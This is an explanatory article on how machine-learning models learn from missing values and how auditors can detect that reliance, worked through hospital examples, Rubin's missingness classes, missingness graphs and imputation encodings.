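# How models learn from missing data, and how auditors can detect it

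## What missing values are and how absence carries information

A value is missing when a record could have held an entry but does not, as when a blood test has no result, a survey question has no answer, or a sensor reading never arrives. Statisticians have mostly treated missing values as a problem to correct, because they can make estimates of an average or a trend wrong. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones, can also use missing values to make predictions. If patients without a certain blood test tend to survive, a model can learn to predict survival from the absence of the test, whether or not its designers intended that.

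The best-studied examples come from hospitals. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) points out that hospital staff collect data to care for patients, and only incidentally for later analysis. A medical record is therefore partly a record of what the staff thought worth checking. So an auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model to find out what drives its outputs and whether it is fit for use, has to look at the missing values as well as the recorded ones.

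### Kinds of absence

A field may be blank because somebody failed to record a value, as when a nurse asks a patient about asthma but never types in the answer. It may also be blank because nobody asked. *Strategies for Handling Missing Data in Electronic Health Record Derived Data* (Wells, Nowacki and colleagues, 2013) calls the first case lack of documentation and the second lack of collection. The difference matters because a decision not to measure, unlike a lost result, usually reflects somebody's judgement about the patient.

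In both cases it makes sense to ask what the value would have been, but this is not always so. A statistics handout, *lecture 1 notes*, contrasts two patients in a drug trial. One drops out but still has a disease score, which nobody recorded. The other dies before the trial ends, and it makes little sense to impute a score (fill the gap with a constant or an estimate) for someone who has died. The textbook chapter *Missing Data Concepts and Motivating Examples* similarly defines missing values as unavailable values that would be meaningful if observed.

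A non-event is something that could have happened and did not, such as an alarm that stayed silent or a disease that a patient never developed. Medical records capture non-events poorly because clinicians write down "diabetes" but rarely "no diabetes". A blank in the list of diagnoses therefore often means that the patient doesn't have the disease. It can also mean that nobody asked, or that nobody recorded the answer, and Wells and colleagues warn that an analyst may be unable to tell these cases apart. Ten years later, Tsiampalis and Panagiotakos (2023) described the same problem in *Methodological issues of the electronic health records' use*. Analysts usually handle it by adopting a convention. The tutorial *Generate Analysis-Ready Data for Real-world Evidence* recommends reading an absent diagnosis as "no disease" and marking an absent laboratory result as missing. This is a sensible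 default, but when doctors often leave a disease undocumented, it will count some patients who have the disease as not having it.

Documents can have gaps too. An omission is content that a document should contain, according to some standard, but does not. For health datasets, one such standard is the set of consensus recommendations *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which calls for documentation to describe the proportion, nature and causes of missing data. A dataset description that leaves this out has an omission even if the dataset has no missing values.

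### A ward with 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical hospital ward of 1,000 patients, clinicians measure lactate, a substance in the blood, in 300. Doctors order the test when they suspect a severe infection or poor blood flow to the tissues. Some patients then die during their stay.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate measured, high | 90 | 50 | 55.6% |
| Lactate measured, normal | 210 | 10 | 4.8% |
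| Lactate not measured | 700 | 14 | 2.0% |
| Whole ward | 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% |

The untested patients did better than the patients whose test came back normal, because the clinicians' choice of whom to test also carried information. They tested the patients they worried about, and even with a normal result, those patients were worse off than the ones nobody worried about.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the blank is worth. Before looking at the lactate column, the risk of death for a patient on this ward is 7.4%. Of the 74 patients who died, 14 had no test, which is 18.9%. Of the 926 who survived, 686 had no test, which is 74.1%. So:

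P(died | not tested) = P(not tested | died) × P(died) / P(not tested) = 0.189 × 0.074 / 0.700 = 0.020

The table gives the 2% directly, but the same calculation in odds shows where the drop comes from. Before we look at the lactate column, the odds of death are 74 to 926, or about 0.080. A blank in that column multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a blank among those who died divided by its probability among those who survived (0.189 / 0.741 ≈ 0.26). The new odds are about 0.020, roughly a quarter of what they were, which is again a risk of 2%.

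A missing test result reflects the judgement of someone who saw the patient's colour and breathing and was not alarmed, though leaving out the test does not itself protect the patient. The record has no column for that person's judgement.

### How much an absence weighs

Absence is evidence only to the extent that we expected presence, and its weight depends on how likely the absence is under each hypothesis. Suppose the ward had picked its 300 patients for testing by lottery. Just as many tests would be missing, but about 70% of those who died and about 70% of those who survived would have no test. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the risk for an untested patient would stay at 7.4%, so a missing test would be no evidence of whether a patient would die.

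A missing value can be surprising without being informative. If 95% of patients get a test regardless of how ill they are, a missing result is unusual but doesn't help predict who will die. Absence is informative only if it is more likely for one outcome than the other, and the same difference in percentage points can matter much more or less depending on how common the test is. Suppose doctors order a rare test for 5% of the patients who will die and 1% of those who will survive. The test's presence multiplies the odds of death by five, while its absence barely changes them, multiplying them by 0.95 / 0.99. If a test is instead given to 99% of those who will die and 95% of those who will survive, its presence barely changes the odds, but its absence multiplies them by 0.01 / 0.05, a fivefold drop. An auditor looking for informative gaps should therefore probably start with the columns that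 are nearly always full. The same arithmetic applies to a silent alarm or an empty log, but it is harder to find out how likely an entry was in the first place.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. For example, after adjustment for age, sex and race, the odds of death were 1.45 times as high for patients who had a white blood cell count as for those who did not. The time of the test also mattered, because doctors seldom draw blood in the middle of the night from someone who seems well. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for patients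 with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one.

The direction of the association varies by test. Agniel and colleagues report that ordering a test was associated with higher odds of death for 211 tests and lower odds for 22, including routine check-up tests such as cholesterol. A missing cholesterol test is therefore, if anything, a mildly bad sign, while a missing blood-gas test is a good one. Interpreting a blank requires some knowledge of why doctors order that test. The data come from two hospitals in 2005 and 2006, and the study used deliberately simple models, so the odds ratios may not apply elsewhere.

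Other records show the same pattern. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 on the scale anaesthetists use to grade general condition had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the much healthier patients in class 1. A recent cancer study, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, lists among the biases in its own data that sicker patients are tested more and that clinicians order tests when they suspect a problem.

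### The mask and Rubin's three mechanisms

A record's mask is a list with a 1 for each feature (column of the data) whose value is missing and a 0 for each one that is present. A patient with a known age, a known heart rate and no lactate result has the mask (0, 0, 1). Some papers instead use 1 for a value that is present, so anyone comparing formulas across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

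The missingness mechanism is the process that decides which values are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may safely ignore that process, which led to a classification that most of the field still uses. M denotes the mask, X_obs the values the record holds, and X_mis the values it lacks.

Data are **missing completely at random (MCAR)** when the probability that a value is missing does not depend on any of the data, observed or missing, so P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M). The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A hospital ward example would be a power cut that wipes out a batch of lactate results.

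Data are **missing at random (MAR)** when P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M | X_obs). The chance that a value is missing may depend on the observed values but, given those, does not depend on the missing values themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues imagine nurses who measure lactate less often in patients with traumatic injuries, in a hospital that records which patients came in with trauma.

Data are **missing not at random (MNAR)** when the probability of the missingness pattern M, P(M | X_obs, X_mis), depends on the missing values X_mis even when the observed values X_obs are known. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that drops heartbeat readings when they are too low, so the gaps depend on the missing readings themselves. Many authors also call gaps MNAR when they depend on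 something nobody recorded.

The term "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because it covers gaps that are not random in the ordinary sense. Specialists have also used it in two different ways, as *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) shows. Suppose two people each have two measurements. The first person's values are 10 and a blank, and the second person's are 4 and 2. Under the weaker definition, which was Rubin's, the data are MAR if the probability of exactly this pattern of gaps is the same whatever value is missing. The stronger definition requires the same for every pattern of gaps and every set of values that could have occurred. The paper recounts an exchange of letters about a dataset with no gaps, in which Heitjan called the data MAR and Diggle disagreed because the chance of observing the variable had depended on its value. The stronger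 definition is more suitable for a model that will be used on new patients, because the gaps in their data will fall in other places.

Rubin's question was also limited to estimating a quantity from incomplete data. Under certain conditions, mainly MAR, an analyst can leave the mechanism out of the calculation and still reach correct conclusions. A predictive model has a different aim, and the fact that a value is missing may improve its predictions even when it makes estimation harder.

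The ward's staff decided whom to test for lactate by how ill each patient seemed, and the record does not include that impression. It very likely tracked the lactate level, which would make the gaps in the lactate column MNAR. They would be MAR if the ward had kept a column for "clinician's concern" and the decision to test had depended only on that column. Real records tend to contain a mixture of mechanisms. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* cites work by Hu and colleagues that found both random and non-random mechanisms in the same clinical data, with white-cell tests, for instance, less likely for patients who were doing well.

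### Informative missingness

For prediction the more direct concept is informative missingness: the mask helps to predict the outcome even when one already knows the observed values. With Y for the outcome, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, define it as dependence between M and Y given X_obs. Put differently, missingness is informative when

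P(Y | X_obs, M) ≠ P(Y | X_obs)

They also connect this to Rubin's classes by proving that MAR gaps are uninformative under two assumptions. The first is that the outcome depends only on the features and some unrecorded factors. The second is that the mask depends only on the observed values, which is a form of MAR that also rules out any influence from the unrecorded factors. Then, by Bayes' rule, learning the mask shouldn't change one's beliefs about the missing values or the unrecorded factors. The mask could help predict the outcome only by giving information about those, so it doesn't help.

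Kobayashi and colleagues claim that gaps are informative if and only if they are missing not at random (MNAR), but they prove only that informative gaps are MNAR. The converse is false. For example, if a scale tends to break down under heavier patients, the missing weights are MNAR, but they don't help predict an outcome unrelated to weight. An auditor who has established that a column is MNAR still has to check whether its gaps predict anything.

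A missing measurement can also cause the outcome, as Kobayashi and colleagues mention in passing. Some of the 14 untested patients who died on the ward may have had an infection that a lactate test would have caught. Going untested added to the risk for those patients, but a model trained on the ward's records would still predict a lower risk because the test was missing.

The direct way to check whether absence carries information is to fit a model with and without the mask. Kobayashi and colleagues did this for patients in a coronary care unit, using laboratory results from the first 48 hours to predict death. Their logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had a log-loss of 0.579 when they filled the gaps with averages and 0.518 when they added the mask. Log-loss penalises putting probability on the wrong outcome, so lower is better. A model can still use the gaps without the mask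 because, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues note, powerful learners can learn to identify the filled-in values.

### Reliance and shortcuts

Informative missingness is a property of the data, and a particular model may or may not use it. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when only that cue changes. To test whether a hospital model relies on a missing lactate value, an auditor could alter the blank entry in a patient's record, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the predicted risk changes.

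A model can rely on missingness without predicting any better. Kobayashi and colleagues gave the records of 500 patients to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and asked them to estimate each patient's risk of death. One version of the records left out unmeasured tests, and the other listed them as "Not measured". Although the medical facts were identical, the estimates for individual patients shifted, some improving and others worsening. Average performance barely changed, with the 14-billion-parameter model's log-loss at 0.533 without the labels and 0.534 with them. It improved to 0.426 when the prompt explained that a missing test reflected a clinician's decision that the patient was stable. A vaguer prompt, which only told the models to consider why values were missing, led the larger ones to raise their risk estimates, which was the wrong direction for that unit.

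A shortcut is a cue that predicts well in the training data but fails when conditions change. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a well-known case in which no data are missing. Patients with asthma who came into hospital with pneumonia got more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died, and a model trained on such records will learn that asthma is protective. Sending those patients home on that basis would be dangerous. Ghassemi and colleagues' example with missing data is troponin-T, which doctors commonly measure only when they think a heart attack is probable. A model that doesn't account for this selection would probably predict too many heart attacks in a hospital that measures troponin more routinely.

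A missing lactate result on the ward could mislead a model in a similar way. Suppose the laboratory runs out of the chemicals for the test and nobody is tested for a month. If the patients are otherwise the same as before, the death rate among the untested is now 7.4%, but a model that learned the old pattern still predicts a 2% risk of death for each of them.

A model can still be right to rely on a missing value. The blank is good evidence as long as clinicians keep choosing whom to test in the same way, but the same model can be dangerous on a ward where they choose differently. Agniel and colleagues argue that analysts who explicitly model these choices can learn something about patients' health from them.

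### The auditor's question

An auditor has to ask whether the model's output depends on a value being missing and, if it does, whether values will be missing for the same reason wherever people use the model.

Auditors first use the records to find out why values are missing, then check how the model receives each gap, which may be as an average, a code or a mask. Next, they test whether the model relies on the gap. If the output changes with the gap, they have to explain that reliance, judge whether it would survive a change in practice, and decide whether to keep, limit or remove it. Auditors also draw their own inferences from absence, such as when a document leaves something out or a log contains no incidents, so, like the model's designers, they need to know how likely an entry was.

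## Finding out why values are missing

An audit of how a model uses missing values starts with finding out who or what determines whether each value is recorded. For a lactate result on the ward, a doctor has to order the test, the patient has to agree to it, a nurse has to take the blood, the laboratory has to run the sample, and software has to file the result under the right patient. A failure at any of these steps leaves the same blank, but a blank left because the doctor saw no need for the test reflects a judgment about the patient's health, unlike one left because a nurse dropped the tube. The auditor therefore writes down the steps for each column that has gaps and finds out which one usually fails.

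### Where gaps come from

In hospitals, a test result is usually missing because the doctor decided not to order the test. Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues (2010), in *Testing bias in clinical databases*, write that doctors usually request tests for patients who they think probably have something abnormal, and spare the others the burden and cost.

People also withhold information about themselves. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) describes two hypothetical surveys. In one, obese students at a school are too embarrassed to give their weight. In the other, the very rich and the very poor refuse to give their income. A missing income therefore suggests that the person is very rich or very poor, and collecting more responses in the same way would not reveal the true spread of incomes.

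Technical failures come closest to producing random gaps, as when students lose their questionnaires or a software update stops logging a field. Even these gaps can follow a pattern. Agniel and colleagues studied two Boston hospitals that learned of most deaths by matching patients' details against a US government file. If a dead patient's details were wrong or incomplete, the match could fail, and the patient was then counted as alive. If a hospital has poorer details for some patients, such as those without a fixed address, most of these errors will involve them.

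Some values are missing because the question does not apply. Security rating companies score organisations by running checks on whatever they can see from outside. If an organisation never installed an email protection, a check on that protection's settings has no result and there is nothing to impute, as with the score of a trial patient who has died. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, trained a model to predict one rating company's email score, which runs from 0 to 100, from 5,188 distinct configurations and 40 checks. Using only the check results, the model had an average error of 1.46 points. The error fell to 0.78 when they added which checks applied and summaries of that pattern. Low-scoring organisations tended to have fewer applicable checks, so the gaps were informative even though nobody had lost or withheld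 anything.

Gaps in coverage leave no blank cells, because the missing person or event has no row. *The Intego database* describes a register of Flemish general practices that may miss events in hospital and that loses people who die or move away, so those who remain are healthier than the population they came from. *Collecting data when missingness is unknown* (Wu, Dahlem and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which 89% of acute psychiatric services did not appear in the electronic health record. To find such gaps, an auditor needs a count from another source, such as insurance claims or a population register.

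### Drawing the process

Once the auditor has an explanation for each gap, a diagram helps to check what it implies. Mohan and Pearl use a missingness graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Every column with gaps gets an extra point for its entry in the mask. In their school survey, if students lose questionnaires by accident, no arrow leads into the mask and the weights are MCAR. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to report their weight, an arrow runs to the mask from age, which the school always knows, and the weights are MAR. If obese students hide their weight, the arrow runs to the mask from obesity itself, and the weights are MNAR.

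A graph of the ward might contain these arrows:

- severity of illness → death
- severity of illness → lactate level
- severity of illness → clinician's concern → decision to test → lactate missing or present

To check whether the outcome and the mask share a cause, the auditor follows the arrows backwards from each and looks for a variable that both paths reach. Here both paths reach severity, so a missing lactate value should help predict death. If the ward had chosen which patients to test by lottery, the path from the mask would have ended at the lottery.

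The auditor then checks whether any column in the record blocks the connection. A column that fully captured the clinician's concern would block it, and a model with that column would learn nothing more from the blank. Heart rate and blood pressure would only weaken the connection, because they depend on severity but measure it imperfectly.

The decision not to test may also affect survival more directly, since a high lactate result can lead to treatment that prevents a death. Mohan and Pearl's graphs normally have no arrows from the mask to the patient, because an empty database cell cannot harm anyone. The ward's graph therefore needs a separate point for the testing decision, with a second arrow leading to treatment.

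Graphs also show where common ways of handling missing data go wrong. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only for patients with a fever or low blood pressure, and the two are unrelated across the ward. Among tested patients, anyone without a fever must have low blood pressure, so the two now look related. An auditor who drops every patient without a lactate result will find this pattern and may mistake it for a real medical relationship. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) warns that discarding incomplete records can create false associations of this kind.

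Adding columns to explain the gaps can also backfire, despite the common advice to include every available variable when correcting an estimate for missing data. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that including a fully recorded extra variable can make gaps MNAR that would otherwise have been MAR. In a Stockholm study of changes in sexual identity, the paper's analysis indicated that income should be left out, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero. The paper's safer rule, which applies when at least one set of extra variables would work, is to include the fully recorded ones that affect either the variables of interest or whether those variables are missing.

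### The evidence from hospital records

The ward's graph is based on the claim that sicker patients get more tests. The large-scale evidence for this comes from Agniel and colleagues' study, in which having a test predicted survival, whatever the result, for 233 of the 272 types of test.

They also compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival, using a test picked at random from each patient's final year of data. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind. They could do this for the 210 types of test that had enough repeats. For 36 types, neither the result nor the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%) of the other 174. The interval was often the most useful single fact. Patients with a normal white blood cell count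 less than a day after an earlier count had a three-year survival rate of 78.9%. The rate was 97.4% for patients with an abnormally low count but no other count in the past year.

When Agniel and colleagues predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, timing was also a better predictor than the test result for 56 of 70 tests. Some of the effect of the hour of the test may be biological, since certain substances in the blood rise and fall over the day, and some reflects whether the patient was staying in the hospital. The study still gives auditors a reason to check more than the mask, because a model that never receives the mask may get much the same information from timestamps and the number of earlier tests.

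Rusanov and colleagues used the anaesthetists' scale because they needed a measure of health that did not depend on how much the hospital had recorded. Compared with the healthiest class, the two middle classes had 1.47 and 3.38 times as many days with laboratory results, and the sickest class had five times as many. The sickest class also had 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as the healthiest. A quarter of all patients had no laboratory results in the preceding year. Anyone who keeps only patients with "enough data", whether for research or to train a model, therefore ends up with an unusually sick group.

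But patients with fuller records are not always sicker. In the same data, patients whose main diagnosis concerned pregnancy or childbirth had laboratory results on an average of 6.3 days, compared with 3.3 for patients with tumours. The likely reason is routine antenatal testing.

Later work has confirmed that measurement patterns predict outcomes and has examined whether they differ between groups of people. In *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) used the records of 23,426 intensive-care patients to predict death within the next 12 hours. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. A model that had the measured values scored 0.85, one that had only counts of measurements and of hours without them scored 0.76, and one that had both scored 0.86. The counts therefore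 contained a lot of predictive information, but most of it was already in the values.

Shi and colleagues also found that, after adjustment for severity and other characteristics, staff recorded blood pressure about 34.2 times in the first 24 hours for White patients, 32.8 times for Black patients and 32.4 times for Hispanic patients. These differences are small, about 4–5%, and laboratory tests showed no consistent pattern. The adjustment is imperfect because the severity score is calculated from recorded measurements.

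Differences in testing may be larger elsewhere in a hospital. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* reports that Black patients discharged from emergency departments were less likely than White patients with the same kinds of diagnosis to have had the associated tests. There was no such gap among patients admitted to hospital. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and White emergency patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency to measure differences in testing, because a model trained on the available results could inherit them.

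A missingness graph shows such a difference as an arrow from the patient's group to the decision to test. If doctors leave more of the seriously ill untested in one group, a missing test is weaker evidence of good health in that group. A model that treats a missing test the same way in every group will underestimate the risk for that group's untested patients. An auditor should therefore compare the outcomes of untested patients across groups, as well as the rates of testing.

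### Gaps stored as "no disease"

So far the auditor could at least see which cells were empty. The convention of reading an absent diagnosis as "no disease" removes even that clue, because the column then holds a 1 if the record contains the code for a disease and a 0 if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues call the resulting problem latent missingness. If z is the patient's true state and o is 1 when someone has observed and recorded it, the stored value is

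x = z × o

so an unrecorded disease becomes a 0. If 200 people in a set of 1,000 have diabetes and clinicians have recorded 150 of them, the column contains 850 zeros, of which 50 are wrong. The mask for that column shows no missing values.

The errors can be systematic. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which clinicians documented severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, less often when the patient was less ill. The sepsis code in those records would mostly mark the worst cases, so a model trained on them might overestimate how deadly sepsis is.

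Auditors can look for contradictions, such as a patient who takes insulin but has no diabetes code, or for a disease that is much rarer in the records than in the population. Correcting individual zeros requires checking them, and Wu and colleagues suggest doing this through subsidised check-ups, patient questionnaires, combining records from several institutions, and having physicians reread the notes. Because checking every zero is impractical, they rank the zeros by how much the model's prediction would change if a 0 became a 1, averaged over possible changes to the patient's other unverified zeros. Checking zeros in this order improved predictions more than checking them at random. However, the zeros that most affect the model's predictions are not necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong.

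### What the data cannot settle

Even with a visible blank and a plausible graph, the records alone cannot confirm the reason for a gap. On the ward, nobody knows how many of the 700 untested patients had high lactate. It could be 210 or it could be 14:

| | If 210 untested patients had high lactate | If 14 did |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: lactate high | 90 | 90 |
| Recorded: lactate normal | 210 | 210 |
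| Recorded: blank | 700 | 700 |
| Deaths in those three groups | 50, 10, 14 | 50, 10, 14 |
| High-lactate patients whom doctors tested | 90 of 300 (30%) | 90 of 104 (87%) |
| Normal-lactate patients whom doctors tested | 210 of 700 (30%) | 210 of 896 (23%) |

If 210 of the untested patients had high lactate, the doctors were no more likely to test a patient with high lactate than one with normal lactate. If only 14 did, the doctors tested nearly nine in ten of the patients with high lactate. The recorded rows are the same in both cases, so a model trained on them would be too, and it would predict a 2% risk for an untested patient.

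The deaths would count against 210 if high lactate were equally dangerous in both groups. Of the tested patients with high lactate, 55.6% died. At that rate, 210 untested patients with high lactate would have meant about 117 deaths, but only 14 of the untested died, so at most about 25 could have had high lactate. However, the doctors may have skipped patients whose lactate was high for a harmless reason. Suppose instead that, among patients with the same outcome, doctors tested without regard to lactate, which is what MAR would mean if survival were the only other column. Lactate was high in 50 of the 60 tested patients who died and 40 of the 240 who survived. Applying those proportions to the untested gives about 126 high cases. The table is consistent with all of these answers, so the choice between them depends on the assumption.

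The difference would matter if the ward began testing everyone. With 210 hidden cases, a model that had learned to treat high lactate as a 55.6% risk of death would raise alarms about all of them, though at most 14 of those patients would die.

*Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) recounts a 2008 result by Molenberghs and colleagues, which shows that every MAR model has an MNAR counterpart that gives the same probabilities to everything observable. Extra assumptions about the shape of the data can sometimes distinguish the two, but the data may not show whether those assumptions hold. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) adds that rival MNAR models may fit equally well and still lead to different conclusions. It recommends sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the analysis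 under several assumptions to see how much the answer changes.

*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) gives a small example. Each record has three measurements, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A third of the records are complete. When the third measurement is +1, a record has a 1/2 chance of losing only that measurement and a 1/6 chance of losing both the second and third. When it is −1, those two chances swap. The observed data look exactly as they would if the gaps were random and each pattern had a 1/3 chance. Yet the missing value is +1 in three-quarters of the records that lack only the third measurement.

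Data can sometimes rule out an explanation for why values are missing. Mohan and Pearl show that a slightly stricter version of MAR than Rubin's is testable when at least two columns have gaps, but not when only one does. If blood-gas results were missing on the ward as well as lactate, an auditor could take patients with a known lactate level who were alike in every complete column, and check whether those with high lactate were more likely to have a blood-gas result. If they were, the gaps would not be MAR in this stricter sense. If they weren't, the result would be consistent with MAR but wouldn't confirm it.

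Ceriscioli and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn the graph under certain conditions, which include that no variable's value directly causes it to be missing, that one variable being missing doesn't cause another to be missing, and that no unrecorded factor influences several variables at once. The ward fails the last condition because severity affects lactate, testing and death but isn't recorded, so their result doesn't apply there. Mathur and colleagues conclude that investigators have to use their knowledge of the subject to justify the mechanism they assume.

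### Evidence from outside the records

A written testing protocol is an easy place to start. If the ward's protocol requires a lactate test whenever someone suspects sepsis, a blank should mean that nobody suspected it. The auditor can then check how closely staff follow the rule by looking for patients who received sepsis treatment without a test.

Interviews can uncover reasons that no document contains, such as a machine being out of use at weekends. They also help because, as Agniel and colleagues note, similar ordering patterns can have different causes in different parts of a hospital. Nurses and laboratory staff are worth interviewing as well as doctors, since values can also go missing at the steps they handle. People may describe what they are supposed to do rather than what they do, so the auditor should compare their accounts with the log of orders.

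Sometimes a machine has recorded values that nobody requested. At a Dutch hospital, Velthove and colleagues used a blood analyser that counted neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, whenever a doctor ordered any related blood test. It stored the count even when the doctor had not asked for it and never saw it. The unrequested counts averaged 8.3 billion cells per litre, against 7.4 billion for the 567 patients whose doctors had requested the count, and 44% of the unrequested counts were abnormally high, compared with 33% of the requested ones. Most of the difference came from patients with cardiovascular disease, and without them both averages were 8.1. All these patients had some blood test, so the comparison cannot describe people who had none, but it shows that patients whose doctors did not request a test can have more abnormal results than those whose doctors did, although one might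 reasonably expect the opposite.

The most direct evidence comes from measuring some of the missing values. Mohan and Pearl mention a version for surveys, in which researchers follow up a random sample of the people who did not respond. On the ward, staff could measure lactate in 50 randomly chosen patients from the 700 whom doctors had decided not to test. If 210 of the 700 have high lactate, about 15 of the 50 should have it. If only 14 of the 700 do, about one of the 50 should. Even this small sample would almost certainly distinguish the two cases. The choice has to be random, because doctors who picked the 50 themselves would again pick the patients who worried them. Staff also have to take the blood at the stage of the stay when the doctor would normally have ordered the test, because lactate can change within hours.

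## How a gap reaches the model and what the model learns from it

Most models do arithmetic on their inputs, so somebody has to discard, replace or flag each blank before training. The preparation code for this is often only a few lines long. The auditor should read it early, because it affects how easily the model can distinguish a gap from a measurement.

### What the model receives instead of a blank

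The table shows what a model could receive for an untested patient on the ward if the team codes a high lactate result as 1 and a normal one as 0.

| Encoding | What the model receives | What remains of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Row dropped | Nothing, because the patient is not in the training data | Nothing |
| Constant or average | The average of the 300 results, 0.3 | All of it, if no real result equals the constant |
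| Estimate from other columns | A number calculated from, say, age and heart rate | Usually most of it, but in a form that is hard to spot |
| Sentinel value | A code such as −1 | All of it, if −1 cannot be a real result |
| Mask column | A filled-in value, plus a 1 in a separate column | All of it |
| Time since last measurement | Hours since the last lactate test | Most of it, plus the age of the last result |
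| Item left out of a prompt | A text with no line about lactate | Whatever follows from knowing which lines to expect |

Two fills that look equally harmless can have very different effects. No tested patient has a result of 0.3, so a model that can treat 0.3 differently from 0 and 1 can still pick out the 700 untested patients. If the team had filled the gaps with the most common result, "normal", the untested patients would look the same as the 210 who tested normal. Of those 910 patients, 24 died, so the model would predict a 2.6% risk for all of them, which is too high for the untested and too low for those who tested normal.

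Sentinel values carry a similar risk. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026), which compares models for tables, describes a preparation step that writes −1 for a missing category and 0 for a missing number. The −1 keeps the gap visible, but the 0 can't be told apart from a real 0 in a column such as "previous admissions", where many patients have none.

Dropping the untested patients' rows postpones the problem until someone uses the model on an untested patient. That person has to enter some lactate value, and entering "normal" produces a predicted risk of 4.8%, more than twice the true rate. Dropping the whole lactate column removes its mask, but timestamps and counts of earlier tests may carry much of the same information, as the Boston laboratory data suggested.

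### One rule for each pattern of gaps

To judge what an encoding costs, it helps to know what the best possible predictor would do. If the aim is to minimise squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among patients with the same observed values and the same gaps:

f*(x_obs, m) = E[Y | X_obs = x_obs, M = m]

When Y is 1 for a death and 0 for survival, that average is the probability of death. With lactate as the only column, f* has one rule for tested patients, which gives 55.6% or 4.8% depending on the result, and another for untested patients, which gives 2.0%.

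The value in each column can be present or missing, so d columns allow 2^d patterns of gaps, and f* may need a different rule for each pattern. Three columns allow eight patterns, and 30 allow more than a billion.

The best prediction rule can differ depending on whether a value is missing, even when the underlying relationship is simple and the gaps are completely random. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is on average half of x₁. When both values are present, the best prediction is x₁ + x₂. When x₂ is missing, it is x₁ + 0.5x₁ = 1.5x₁. The weight on x₁ rises from 1 to 1.5 because x₁ is now also used to estimate x₂. If x₂ tended to go missing when it was high, the rule would change again.

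The most direct way to build f* is to fit a separate model for each pattern. *Missing Data and Prediction* (2017) tested this in simulations. When the outcome depended on the mask, separate models had lower error than most of the alternatives, and one method that used mask columns did similarly well. The difficulty is that many patterns are rare. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) tried separate models on 678 accident patients at a Bordeaux trauma centre, using age and three columns that sometimes had gaps. All eight patterns occurred, but 424 patients had complete records and only two lacked all three values.

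The error measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The separate models scored 0.129 on the complete records. For the 15 patients whose records lacked two particular values, they scored 0.343, which is worse than predicting 50% for everyone (0.25).

The Bordeaux data are weak evidence about which method is best. Overall, the separate models scored 0.165, against 0.228 and 0.299 for two methods based on imputation. But 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, and predicting a 21.7% risk for every patient would have scored 0.170. The separate models barely beat that and the imputation methods did worse, so those two probably had some problem besides how they handled gaps. Catoire and colleagues attribute the worst score to a model too simple to let the effect of one column depend on whether another was missing.

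### Why filling a gap leaves its signal in place

In practice, most teams fill the gaps and train a single model. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that, for almost any way of filling the gaps, a sufficiently flexible learner with enough data reaches f*, the best possible predictor. The result holds for any missingness mechanism, including MNAR.

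The proof is geometric, and two columns are enough to illustrate it. Each patient is a point on a plane, with heart rate on the horizontal axis and lactate, now an exact number, on the vertical axis. Patients with both values scatter across the plane. If the team fills every missing lactate with 1.8, all the untested patients land on the horizontal line at 1.8. Tested patients almost never fall exactly on that line, so a point on it is almost certainly an untested patient. A learner that can fit any shape can apply one rule on the line and another everywhere else.

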